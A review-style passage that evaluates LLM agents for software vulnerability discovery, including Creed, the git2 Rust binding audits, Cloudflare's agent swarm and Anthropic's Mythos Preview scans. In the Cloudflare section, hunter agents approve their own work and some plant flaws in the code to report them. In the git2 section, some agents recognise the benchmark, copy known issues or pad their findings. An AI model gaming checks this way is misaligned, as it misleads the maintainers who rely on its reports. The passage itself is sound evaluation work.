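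These inputs don't look suspicious to a reader. A long password is normally good, and its danger here depends on a limit inside somebody else's code. CrossHair tries such values because it doesn't filter inputs by plausibility or relevance. An agent assigned to edge cases had examined every file and evidently still missed the problem, so for this type of bug, generating failing inputs helped in a way that naming the category did not.

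The direct inspection was better at finding code that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. Wrong output accounted for 57% of the bugs it found, and crashes for 29%. These proportions were roughly reversed for the combined system, including the bugs noticed while writing contracts.

Both totals include false positives. In a blind review of 50 bugs from each method, one of the researchers judged 72% of the combined system's and 70% of the inspection's to be real. Most of the rest were intended behaviour or unreachable in practice. The comparison also counts functions rather than bugs, so if each method found a different bug in the same function, they are counted as one bug found by both. The combined system cost at least $2,821, against about $1,640 for the inspection and its tests. Part of that difference could have paid for another inspection.

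### Coarse categories

Wu and colleagues also compared MulVul, which routes code to a separate agent for each broad CWE category, with other detectors on C and C++ functions with 130 types of flaw. MulVul's average F1 score across the types was 34.8%, compared with 24.6% for the best competing detector and 3.9% for GPT-4o, the model MulVul uses, when given a plain prompt.

Dividing the work by category accounted for less than half of this improvement. A version without the category agents still scored 28.6%, about six points lower than the full system. Even that difference may overstate the value of the categories, because each category agent consulted adds a model call per function. Removing the retrieved examples of similar code reduced the full system's score to 21.8%, and replacing the automatically tuned prompts with handwritten ones reduced it to 22.8%.

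### Looking for mistaken assumptions

Creed, the system that Liu and Böhme tested on their 50 vulnerable functions, runs an open-ended search with a detailed procedure and no list of flaw types. It uses a single prompt to have the model work out what the code does, what its developer must have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail.

One of the functions handles logins for a learning site called PolarLearn. It gives the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password, so the developer presumably assumed that an outsider couldn't tell the two apart. But the function runs a slow calculation on the password only if the user exists, and the delay reveals which accounts are real. Of the five methods in the test, only Creed found this flaw.

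| | Flaws explained correctly (of 50) | Of 21 that no general pattern covers | Findings per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 15 | 7.9 |
| Prompt with extended reasoning | 34 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step expert prompt | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial (agents debate findings) | 21 | 9 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |

All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Liu and Böhme, 21 of the 50 flaws have no general pattern that could help a static analyser find them, because they depend on what a check or a permission means in the particular application. For example, one function let users cancel other people's payments because it checked only that the payment belonged to the same site.

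Creed found 39 flaws in a sample of 50, and the prompt with extended reasoning found 34. That lead is small for the sample size. Even if Creed found every flaw the other prompt did, a standard paired test would give p = 0.06. But the gap was wider when the researchers also ran both on the corrected functions. Creed reported the flaw before the fix and not after it in 33 cases, and the other prompt did so in 26. The more cautious conclusion is that a model that isn't told the type of flaw can still find many that no general pattern covers, and that asking about assumptions probably helps.

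Liu and Böhme also checked the first finding for each function by hand, which few such studies do. Of these 50 findings, 23 were the known flaw, 14 were other real vulnerabilities and 13 were false. Counting only the known flaws as correct would have given a precision of 46% instead of 74%. In ten of the 13 false findings, code elsewhere in the program prevented the problem, and Creed analyzes only one function at a time.

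Adding a debate among agents to filter Creed's reports reduced the findings per known flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but it also cut the number of flaws found from 39 to 18. Even without the filter, Creed missed some flaws that can only be recognized by knowing the application's own rules. For example, one program let users share files they weren't allowed to download, which is a flaw only because that program's policy forbids it.

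## Repeated AI audits of Rust code with different guidance

Momeu and Sen ran the closest published test of whether a list of flaw types changes what AI auditors find. They had agents audit the same library 24 times, mainly varying the guidance that came before the request.

### What a safe binding promises

Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, for instance by reading a value after the program has freed it. But it can't check C code, and many Rust programs depend on libraries written in C. Programmers therefore write bindings, which are Rust libraries that call the C code internally and offer their users ordinary Rust functions. The calls into C sit in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over responsibility for memory safety from the compiler. *Crustify* (2026), which describes a tool that writes bindings automatically, says the purpose of a binding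 is to let its users rely on normal Rust idioms "rather than uphold a memory-safety discipline themselves".

A binding is sound if no program written entirely in safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour through it. After undefined behaviour the language guarantees nothing, so the program may crash, return nonsense or let an attacker in. These three lines, simplified from an example that Momeu and Sen give, use ssh2, a binding to a C library for logging in to remote computers:

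```rust
let first = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
let second = session.auth_methods("root").unwrap();
println!("{first}");
```

Each call queries the server for the login methods it accepts. The C library stores the answer in a buffer and frees that buffer at the next call, so the last line reads freed memory. A C programmer must know not to use the first answer after calling again. The binding doesn't express this rule in Rust's types, so the compiler accepts the program.

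To find such a defect, an auditor has to work out the C library's rule, notice that the binding doesn't enforce it, and write a new program that breaks the rule. A binding's own tests seldom break it, because the people who write them use the library as they meant it to be used.

Bindings can go wrong in other ways too. Some of their functions are marked `unsafe`, and the documentation must state the conditions for calling them safely. If it omits a condition, even a careful caller can cause undefined behaviour. A binding can also behave differently from the C library, for example by dropping an error that the library reported. And it can contain `unsafe` code where safe code would do, which is harmless if the code is correct but gives later auditors more to check.

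### The design

The agents audited git2, a binding to a C library for the version control system Git. Momeu and Sen chose it because their earlier audits had found many defects in it. The agents could read the Rust and C code, write and run programs, use tools that detect memory errors, and read the internet. The study used four pieces of guidance.

| Guidance | Content |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Properties that a binding should have. The request limited the audit to three: no undefined behaviour, sufficient documented conditions for `unsafe` functions, and the same behaviour as the C library |
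| Hazards | Nine ways in which such code reaches undefined behaviour, such as freeing an object twice, offered as a starting point |
| Evidence rules | One root cause per finding, the strongest evidence the defect allows, and no claim beyond that evidence |
| Target | An instruction to keep going until at least 25 findings satisfy the evidence rules |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with openly available weights, ran under six conditions: no guidance, each of the four pieces of guidance alone, and all four together. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, ran only with no guidance or with all four pieces. Three runs of each condition gave 24 audits. Each agent had three hours and a budget of $10 (DeepSeek) or $15 (Claude), and none spent its full budget.

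Nobody knows how many defects git2 contains, so Momeu and Sen couldn't calculate recall. Counting the real defects that agents reported wasn't enough either, because agents could copy them from git2's public issue tracker. For example, 21 of the 24 audits reported that a program could use a comparison of two versions on one thread while another thread used the same repository. Eleven of those 21 findings cited the existing public issue about it.

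Some of the public issues were reports from the researchers' own earlier audits, and each of these reports ended with a line naming their tool. In 15 of DeepSeek's 18 runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark. In several runs, the agent reproduced the listed issues before searching for anything else.

Momeu and Sen therefore counted distinct real defects that nobody had reported publicly, here called new defects. The audits found 86 distinct defects, of which 51 were new. Copying known issues doesn't raise this count, but a run that works on them still has less time to find others.

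### What each kind of guidance did to the count

| Model and guidance | New defects in each run | Found by any run | Found by all three | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, none | 15, 19, 28 | 32 | 10 | $9.46 |
| Claude, everything | 12, 18, 16 | 26 | 6 | $10.20 |
| DeepSeek, none | 18, 0, 14 | 23 | 0 | $0.93 |
| DeepSeek, objectives | 7, 1, 5 | 7 | 1 | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek, hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 26 | 6 | $1.44 |
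| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 2, 7, 9 | 14 | 0 | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek, target | 30, 30, 22 | 38 | 16 | $3.02 |
| DeepSeek, everything | 14, 20, 18 | 25 | 10 | $2.87 |

The target clearly helped DeepSeek. Momeu and Sen ran no statistical tests, and comparing three runs with three others can't show much. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so chance alone would perfectly separate the groups in a chosen direction 1 time in 20. But all three target runs also beat all 15 other DeepSeek runs. If guidance made no difference, a given condition would take the top three places among 18 runs once in 816 times, and one of the six conditions would do so about once in 136.

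The other differences are much less certain. The runs with objectives look much worse than the unguided ones, but the worst run had no guidance, so Momeu and Sen call the difference a tendency. With the hazards, the totals varied less, but the best total was no higher.

Most of this seems to come from how long the agents kept working. DeepSeek's six conditions rank in the same order by average spending and by average number of new defects. Finding more defects could also have raised spending, since writing them up costs money. But three DeepSeek runs, one with no guidance, one with objectives and one with evidence rules, restated issues from the tracker and stopped within 19 minutes, having spent at most $0.40 of their $10 budgets. Each found at most two new defects. No run with the hazards or the target stopped this way.

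If a third of unguided runs stop early, there is a 30% chance that none of three runs will. The hazards may therefore have prevented early stops, or the result may be due to chance.

The guidance didn't help Claude discover more flaws. Claude already filed 30 or more findings in its unguided audits, so a target of 25 required no extra findings. In a further audit with all the guidance and a request for at least 60 findings, Claude filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes. However, Claude always received the target together with an instruction to consider only three objectives, which may have hidden some of the target's benefit.

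### Different defects or different numbers?

An appendix sorts the defects from each run by class, so we can check whether guidance changed what the agents found. The table below averages the three runs of each condition. It includes both public and new defects but omits those the judge considered trivial. A panic is Rust's way of halting a program when something goes wrong. Wrong behaviour and panics share a column because agents given the objectives tended to report panics as differences from the C library.

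| Average defects per run | Undefined behaviour | Wrong behaviour and panics | Leaks | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, none | 16.7 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Claude, everything | 15.3 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, none | 18.0 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek, objectives | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, hazards | 20.0 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 14.7 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, target | 23.3 | 24.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
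| DeepSeek, everything | 23.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The listed hazards were all routes to undefined behaviour, so if the list had directed the search, undefined behaviour should have made up a larger share of the defects found. Instead, the results of the runs given the list were very similar to those of the two unguided runs that didn't stop early, which averaged 20.5 cases of undefined behaviour, 14.5 of wrong behaviour or panics, and 4 leaks. There is no sign here that the list led DeepSeek to different kinds of defect.

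The hazard list also had little effect on which individual defects the runs found. The two productive unguided runs shared 9 of the 23 new defects they found between them, an overlap of 39%. The average overlap between two runs with the list was about 42%, calculated from the published totals. The list therefore made the runs far more alike in how many defects they found than in which ones. For Claude, the average overlap was lower with all the guidance (39%) than without any (48%).

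The open searches also found few cases of undefined behaviour outside the list. Of the 36 distinct cases from all 24 audits, 35 fit one of the nine hazards. This high proportion is less impressive because some of the hazards are broad (one covers any unchecked value that crosses between Rust and C), and the researchers had already audited the same library before the study.

Momeu and Sen don't report how many defects any two conditions both found, which would answer the question most directly. But the target runs found 38 of the 51 new defects, so all the other audits together added only 13. The target runs must therefore have found at least half of the 26 new defects that the runs with hazards found. Beyond that, the conditions could have found largely the same defects or rather different ones.

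### Classes that agents ignored until somebody named them

Naming a flaw class in the audit objectives visibly affected two types of finding. The first was insufficient documentation of `unsafe` functions. In unguided audits, Claude filed nothing about it, and DeepSeek only restated a public issue about missing safety comments. When the objectives named the class, both models filed such findings, up to three defects per audit.

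These 17 findings were rather weak. Nine had no support beyond argument. Only six came with a program that followed the documentation and still caused undefined behaviour, and four of those showed the same omission. The model that judged the findings rated 14 trivial, while a second model rated 14 real, two trivial and one false. The guidance clearly affected what agents looked at, but it may have led them to as few as one worthwhile defect.

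Momeu and Sen attribute the low yield to git2, where most `unsafe` functions are variants of one function and share the same conditions. That fits their other audits, which found 19 such defects in a different library, although those were also trivial. The nine hazards also included, in last place, `unsafe` functions whose documented conditions are insufficient, but the appendix shows no non-trivial documentation defect from those runs. Mentioning a flaw type near the end of a list of examples apparently directs an auditor less strongly than assigning it that flaw type.

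The second type was unnecessary `unsafe` code, which no unguided audit reported. Momeu and Sen then ran one audit in which they gave Claude all the guidance and asked it to look only for this type. In 56 minutes, Claude filed 28 findings, each with a patch. Together, the patches removed 85 uses of the keyword `unsafe`, and the library still compiled and passed its tests. The judge rated nine of the findings trivial and none false.

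This change is about as clear as 24 audits and one extra could show, but it probably doesn't mean that unguided agents couldn't see this code. Unnecessary `unsafe` code isn't a bug while it is correct, so an agent told to find defects has good reason to pass over it. When the class was named, the agent learned that the person ordering the audit wanted such findings. Guidance could also help an auditor notice a bug that it would otherwise miss but would report if it saw it. The experiment gives much less evidence of that benefit.

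### Naming a class and restricting the search to it

The objectives named three classes of flaw, and the request included the instruction "Audit no other objective." Naming the classes could explain any gain, and the restriction could explain any loss.

The appendix suggests that much of the loss came from the restriction on scope. With objectives, DeepSeek averaged 19 defects per run instead of 34. Findings of undefined behaviour, which remained in scope, fell only from 18 to 16, well within the variation between runs. Leaks and other defects, which the instruction excluded, disappeared. More than half of the overall drop was in defects that were already public. The agents could have copied these from the tracker, so they may have seen many of them and left them out.

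The fall in wrong behaviour and panics, from 11 to 3, is harder to interpret. A panic counts as a difference from the C library only if the agent treats it as one, and DeepSeek reported 15 defects of this combined class when it had all the guidance, including the same restriction. The runs with objectives also cost half as much as the unguided ones. Momeu and Sen conclude that a narrow scope limits the search as well as the reporting. This is plausible, but the appendix doesn't separate new defects by class, so it is unclear how many of the missing ones were out of scope.

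A condition that named the three classes and also invited any other defect would have separated the two effects. The hazard list comes closest, since it includes the words "a defect that fits none of them is still a defect", and DeepSeek kept reporting leaks and panics with that list. But the hazards name different things from the objectives, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

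Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested another prompt that names categories without restricting the search. Their target was a production program of about 150 files that passes requests to language models, and its vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The minimal prompt asked for security vulnerabilities. The longer one told the model to look for any security issue it could find and included a table of 27 categories, the last being anything not listed.

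| Confirmed vulnerabilities in each of two runs | Minimal prompt | Prompt with categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88, 72 | 91, 82 |
| Composer-2.5 | 74, 71 | 93, 90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36, 25 | 81, 62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16, 10 | 19, 23 |

All four models found more flaws on average with the longer prompt, though GPT-5.5's results overlap. The increase can't be attributed to the table of categories alone, because the longer prompt also included instructions to think like an attacker, an explanation of how to rule out false alarms and descriptions of ways around login checks.

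The sizes of these improvements are doubtful. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 vulnerabilities with the minimal prompt and 71.5 with the long prompt alone. Six further conditions added information about the program to the long prompt, such as which functions call which, and in those its averages were only between 31.5 and 42. Either the extra information cancelled most of the benefit, or something else differed between the runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the results for the long prompt alone from a separate experiment, in which each GLM-5.1 run cost $70.80, compared with $13.30 with the minimal prompt. Still, the results give no reason to think that including a list of categories makes an open-ended prompt worse.

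Restricting a search can still be useful when somebody knows what to look for. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, prompts that named only the correct flaw type helped models find the known flaw. They also led Claude and the Qwen models to report fewer findings, and for most models they took less time than prompts asking for everything in the OWASP Top 10. One would expect these effects from a smaller task. Whether they are an improvement depends on whether the missing findings would have been useful.

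### False findings and unusable ones

The 24 audits produced 838 findings, of which the judge rated one false and nine unclear. The false finding was a panic reported as a defect, although the function's documentation describes it. By comparison, when Li and colleagues tested coding agents, 79% of Claude Code's warnings and 20% of Codex's were false.

Newer models and the ability to run programs probably explain part of the difference. The standard for a real flaw also helped, because a binding is unsound if any safe program could misuse it, even if none ever has. An agent therefore doesn't need to show that an attacker can reach the flaw in a real application. A finding copied from the tracker also counted as real if the public issue was real.

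Claude Fable 5.2 judged the findings without being shown which model or guidance had produced them, but it did not run anything. It comes from the same company as one of the tested models, Claude Opus 5.5, which was the second scorer. Opus 5.5 graded 50 randomly chosen findings, 15 of which it had written, and found none false. That result only limits the false share to below about 6%. No person graded findings. The two models disagreed over the documentation of `unsafe` functions, which shows that their judgments can differ widely for a whole class, so small differences between conditions in that class mean little.

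Agents did a better check by rerunning the programs included as evidence. Of the 50 sampled findings, 33 had a runnable program, and 31 of those gave the stored result again. The other 17 findings had no program to run, and this is where the evidence rules made a difference. The table shows how many findings met those rules, including findings from agents that had not received them.

| Guidance | Findings filed | Met the evidence rules |
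|---|---|---|
| Claude, none | 99 | 50 (51%) |
| Claude, everything | 100 | 81 (81%) |
| DeepSeek, none | 87 | 27 (31%) |
| DeepSeek, objectives | 53 | 21 (40%) |
| DeepSeek, hazards | 111 | 19 (17%) |
| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| DeepSeek, target | 190 | 67 (35%) |
| DeepSeek, everything | 133 | 99 (74%) |

Without the evidence rules, agents mostly failed by offering an argument instead of test output, or by combining several root causes in one report. The target alone encouraged repetition, and one run split a single root cause into ten findings. DeepSeek with only the evidence rules found few new defects, but it still produced nearly twice as many usable reports as it did without guidance. The target alone would rank highest in an evaluation that counted findings, but a maintainer who has to read them would probably prefer all the guidance together.

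A practitioner's report on AI audits of Rust code, published by Openwall (2026), describes confirmation by running a program as "the main quality gate". Its pipeline discards or downgrades any suspected flaw without a working demonstration. The git2 audits support requiring evidence, but not quite for that reason. They filed 505 findings about defects for which at least one audit had stored a report from a memory-checking tool. In 231 of those findings, the agent ran nothing and relied on the code or the public issue, and the judge considered all 231 real. The demonstration is useful mainly because the maintainer doesn't have to trust the agent.

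Requiring a program that demonstrates the defect also led agents to leave some real defects unfiled. The audits listed 716 suspicions that the agents had decided not to file, and the judge disagreed with 104 of those decisions. Most of the 104 were real defects that the agents had left undecided because they lacked such a program.

### Defects that only one audit found

Of the 51 new defects, 15 appeared in only one of the 24 audits, while 14 appeared in at least half. If an auditor with a different list had found one of those 15, the find could easily have been due to chance rather than the list. Galea Curmi and Wilde saw similar variation when they ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each with the same instructions. For 21 of the 24, the two runs overlapped by 41% to 60%.

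Momeu and Sen suggest that repeating an audit uses a budget better than lengthening it, but they didn't test this, and their results don't clearly support it. Three unguided DeepSeek runs cost $2.79 in total and found 23 distinct new defects, while a single run with the target cost $3.02 on average and found 27. Three runs with the target found 38, so repetition did help once each run was thorough.

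The two models also found mostly the same defects. With all the guidance, Claude's three runs found 26 new defects and DeepSeek's three found 25, and both models found 18 of them. Adding the second model therefore contributed seven or eight more defects, but three more runs of the first model might have contributed about as many.

### A library with little left to find

Giving an agent a target number of defects could lead it to invent findings. To test this, Momeu and Sen had both models audit aws-lc-rs, a binding to Amazon's cryptography library. Earlier audits of aws-lc-rs had found few serious defects. Each model ran three times with all the guidance, a target of 25 unknown defects and a request to look only for undefined behaviour.

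The six runs produced one or two findings each. All of them found the same real defect, in which the binding treated part of an encryption key's data as initialised although the C code had never written to it. The other three findings were trivial, and the judge rated none false. In every run, the auditor reported how far it had fallen short of the target and stopped of its own accord.

This is good evidence that these two models don't make things up when given an impossible target, at least when they also have rules about evidence. The experiment didn't test the target without those rules, the condition that produced so much repetition in git2. Restricting the request to undefined behaviour also made the target harder to meet, because the agents couldn't count defects of other classes. Earlier audits of aws-lc-rs had found 23 of those, 19 of them trivial gaps in documentation.

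### Audits of 19 libraries and programs and of the Linux kernel

The comparison of guidance covers only git2, and Momeu and Sen had developed their prompt in pilot rounds on that code, so the prompt may suit git2 better than other libraries. They later built a revised version into their Crustify tool and applied it to 16 widely used bindings and three programs that depend on them.

These audits produced 269 distinct confirmed findings: 213 cases of undefined behaviour, 33 insufficient descriptions of `unsafe` functions and 23 differences from the underlying library. All but nine came with a program that demonstrated the defect. The median audit cost $42. The researchers reported 78 of the findings to maintainers, who have fixed 24 and rejected none. The maintainers' responses are a sounder check than the AI judges, although the researchers had reviewed the reports first and left out 24 trivial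 ones.

A single audit of the Rust code in the Linux kernel found another 15 defects, four of them in the documented conditions of `unsafe` functions. All 15 require kernel code to use a function in a particular way, and none is known to be reachable by an ordinary program.

These results show that the method works beyond git2, but without open-ended audits of the same code to compare against, it is unclear what the lists contributed.

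Momeu and Sen removed the hazards from their revised prompt because including them had not raised the best result. Trail of Bits' *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (2026) describes a tool that instead directs Claude Code to look for more than a dozen classes of Rust bug, including mistakes at the boundary with C. Momeu and Sen kept the objectives, but agents now report defects they notice outside the chosen objectives instead of discarding them. They also suggest in the prompt that each objective have its own agent, much as Cloudflare has done with attack types. Their experiment on git2 didn't compare this division with the same number of agents given a general task.

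## Cloudflare's audit with one agent per attack type

The internet company Cloudflare audits its own code with a swarm of AI agents guided by a list of attack types. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the system as it worked in May, and *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives figures from June, when it covered 128 code repositories. Because both Cloudflare posts describe a system in use rather than an experiment, they show what such a swarm produces at scale but offer little to compare it with.

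### How the swarm works

The audit of a repository begins with mapping. An agent reads the code from the top down, with subagents for the various parts, and describes where outside data enters and which parts shouldn't trust each other. It also draws up the first tasks, each of which pairs one attack type with one area of the code. For the airline's website, one task might be to look for injection in the booking code, and another to look for missing access checks in the same code. Cloudflare typically ran about fifty agents, which it calls hunters, on these tasks at once. Hunters can compile and run code as well as read it.

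After a hunter reports a flaw, ordinary software checks that the files cited in the report exist. A separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare separated the roles because hunters that judge their own work approve everything. Some hunters edited the program so that their attack would succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. Each finding therefore needs a demonstration that works on the unmodified code, and the hunter must first say who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses.

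Other agents merge reports that share a root cause. If a flaw is in a library that several programs use, another agent checks which of those programs let an outsider's input reach the flaw, and creates new tasks for them.

The harness tracks its progress on a grid of code areas by attack types. When a cell still looks thinly covered, the harness queues another search there. A program with 20 areas and 15 attack types already has 300 cells.

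### A list that grows during the audit

Only about ten attack types are built in, including injection, memory corruption and timing side channels, where the time an operation takes reveals a secret. The mapping agent can add types for the particular repository, each with its own method of investigation. This addresses the most obvious weakness of a fixed list, which can't include flaws that depend on what one program is for. An agent mapping the airline's website could add "refunds that exceed the payment" as a type, but it would have to identify that type from a first reading of the code, before the hunting began.

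A hunter that notices something promising outside its task can start a new agent to pursue it while continuing its own work. These extra tasks make up about 9% of the total, ranging from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model. The ability to start new agents addresses the risk that agents with a narrow assignment will report nothing else, as happened with memory leaks in the git2 audits.

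Cloudflare found that models drift towards attack types that have already worked for them. Repeated searches of the grid's thin cells send agents back to the types they have neglected. Human testers may drift in a similar way, since more than half of the flaws that students found by exploring OpenMRS were cross-site scripting.

Cloudflare has also published the instructions for an earlier, simpler version of the audit. *security-audit-skill*, Cloudflare's description of them, lists "wildcard" and "obvious-things" prompts alongside the named attack types, so part of the search may be close to open-ended. The instructions also include extra sets of types for particular kinds of software, such as mobile apps and programs built around language models.

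The harness is now part of an invitation-only service for customers, which runs on OpenAI's models. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the service's mapping stage also uses live traffic, so hunters can focus more on code that handles many requests or has recently been attacked.

A grid still can't show gaps for flaw types that nobody has thought of, because those types have no column. This matters because Cloudflare tests prompt changes by checking whether they alter the number of covered cells in a repository set aside for testing. A prompt could do well on that measure without finding any more flaws.

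Searching cells again can also produce more false reports. The harness treats an empty report as a sign of a shallow search and repeats the task. That makes sense if a tool crashed, but in a cell with no flaws, it gives the model another chance to report a false one. If nearly all of the 300 cells are clean and a hunter files a false report in 5% of clean cells, the first pass produces about 15 false reports for the validating agents to catch, and repeating the search in cells with no reports adds about 14 more.

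Because the list changes during the audit, Cloudflare's results are weak evidence of how well a fixed list would have done. It would help to know how many confirmed flaws came from the built-in types, the types written for each repository and the extra tasks, but Cloudflare reports only what share of the tasks were extra.

### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 findings

Cloudflare gives these totals for the life of the system up to June.

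| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the hunters | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Pool after adding another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Duplicates in the pool | 5,442 |
| Wrong repository or low risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58% of the candidates survived validation, but not all of the other 42% were false. Some were duplicates, some needed a person to reproduce them, and Cloudflare deliberately sent others elsewhere. Cloudflare also tunes the hunters to over-report, because a minor weakness may become serious when combined with another. Dividing 7,245 by 20,799 wouldn't give the swarm's precision either, because the pool includes roughly 1,800 findings from the other harness.

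Duplicates made up 39% of the pool, even though the first stage had already merged some. A duplicate may mean that hunters with different attack types found the same flaw, but it can also repeat a finding from the other harness or a problem that staff had already recorded. Cloudflare doesn't say how many duplicates came from hunters with different types, which would be direct evidence of whether those hunters find different flaws.

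The share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, while the share that survived rose from 35% to 58%. If these percentages are shares of the same total, almost a third of the candidates now fall into neither group. Cloudflare attributes the fall in rejections to better background information from the mapping stage, which is plausible because a hunter given information about which inputs an attacker controls should make fewer mistakes about them. But a less strict validator or a better hunting model could also have reduced rejections, and Cloudflare changes its models and prompts often.

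It is also unknown how many real flaws the validators throw out. Such filters can discard many of them, as the debate did when it removed more than half of the flaws Creed had found. Cloudflare requires a working demonstration, which probably removes some too, as a similar rule did in the git2 audits. Agents can request missing equipment, such as a different operating system to test on, and the harness repeats the task if a person supplies it. They had filed 25,472 such requests by June.

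A second model then reassesses the surviving findings using information about how Cloudflare runs each program, and a person must approve every fix. Cloudflare does not report what share of the 7,245 findings its engineers confirmed. The closest available evidence of human judgement is in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them serious, and that Cloudflare's staff considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives neither rate.

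Cloudflare claims no recall. It watches instead whether repeated runs keep finding new flaws, and they do.

### Narrow tasks against one exhaustive agent

Cloudflare concludes that many parallel agents with narrow tasks cover more than one agent told to be exhaustive, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Cloudflare estimates that in a repository of 100,000 lines, a single session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the code before reaching that limit. The software then condenses the earlier text, and the model may lose findings it has already made. The June system keeps each agent below a quarter of its limit.

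This is a good argument for dividing the work, but not specifically for dividing it by flaw type. Cloudflare contrasts a request to find vulnerabilities in a repository with a request to look for command injection in one function. The second request also includes information about the nearby trust boundary, a description of the program and a record of earlier searches. If it gives better results, any of these differences could be responsible. The full harness also differs from a single agent in the number of agents, total computing effort and validation. Cloudflare publishes no comparison that changes one of these factors at a time.

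Some of Cloudflare's observations point to causes other than the list. The company says the biggest jump in quality came from giving hunters an isolated place to run and crash programs. The hunters also had access to Semgrep's static analyser but didn't use it once in a month.

Before building the harness, Cloudflare used a single-session audit that already assigned one hunter to each attack type. The harness kept the original bug classes and attack scenarios almost unchanged. Any improvement over the earlier audit must therefore come mostly from other changes, such as saving results between runs, adding more agents and returning to areas that had been covered thinly. Such an improvement would be a useful result about how to organise a search, but it would not show how searching with a list compares with searching without one.

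One run of that earlier audit found roughly half of the vulnerabilities that repeated runs found in total. This measures how much a list-guided audit varies when repeated, not how well a lone agent does in open-ended search. The exact figure means little, because Cloudflare doesn't say how many runs it combined, and one run's share shrinks as the total grows. It is still consistent with the git2 experiment, where one unguided run of Claude found on average 65% of the new defects that three such runs found together.

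The flaws that a single run found also tended to be simpler, so repeating the audit with the same list changed the kind of flaw it found. Someone who ran a list-guided audit once and an open-ended audit ten times could easily attribute the subtle flaws to the open-ended instructions rather than to the extra runs.

Cloudflare also says that different models each find a different share of the flaws in the same code. In May it was less emphatic, reporting that other leading models in the same harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" as Mythos Preview. Without repeated runs of each model, neither remark shows how much the choice of model matters.

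### Anthropic's search with a one-paragraph prompt

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview seem at first to contradict Cloudflare. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code, a place to run it and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability, without naming any flaw types. The model found serious flaws in widely used operating systems, browsers and cryptography libraries, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

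Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of the model, each free to look for any type of flaw but asked to focus on a different file, partly so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

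The ratings set sensible priorities, but they may also have steered it towards certain kinds of flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.

The search also relied on repetition. The researchers ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

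The OpenBSD flaw shows a possible advantage of not assigning hunters a flaw type. It combines a missing range check, an arithmetic overflow and a write through an invalid pointer. The missing check is usually harmless by itself, and the faulty write is normally unreachable. A hunter assigned only one of these types might have dismissed its part of the problem, but it might equally have followed the lead, as Cloudflare's hunters can. The example therefore shows only that a serious flaw need not fit one type.

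Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe involve memory safety, but this doesn't show what a model looks for without guidance. The researchers chose important programs that are mostly written in C and C++, had long experience with memory flaws, and could confirm such flaws reliably with a standard tool. They also report many logic flaws, such as ways to log in without a password, where the program runs normally but breaks its own security rules, but they don't say how many flaws of each type they found.

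The precision figures come from a later, larger scan. According to Anthropic, by late May Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical findings. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them. The 90.6% doesn't cover the roughly 17,000 lower-rated findings, which could be less reliable. Anthropic doesn't describe the prompts for this scan, so the precision of the one-paragraph prompt may be different.

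### What the two searches have in common

Both companies divided the work among many agents, had the model decide where to look first, let it run code, and had a separate agent check its findings. Anthropic's success shows that a strong model can find many serious flaws without a list of types, provided that something else spreads the search across the program. It is not evidence against Cloudflare's view that narrow parallel tasks work better than one exhaustive agent, because Anthropic also divided the work.

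The two reports can't show which approach finds more flaws, or whether the approaches find different ones. The companies searched different code. Cloudflare counts bugs sent to its own teams, including minor ones, while Anthropic's most thoroughly checked figures cover only findings the model rated as serious. Neither company knows how many flaws it missed, and Cloudflare doesn't publish its total costs, so the flaws found per dollar can't be compared either.

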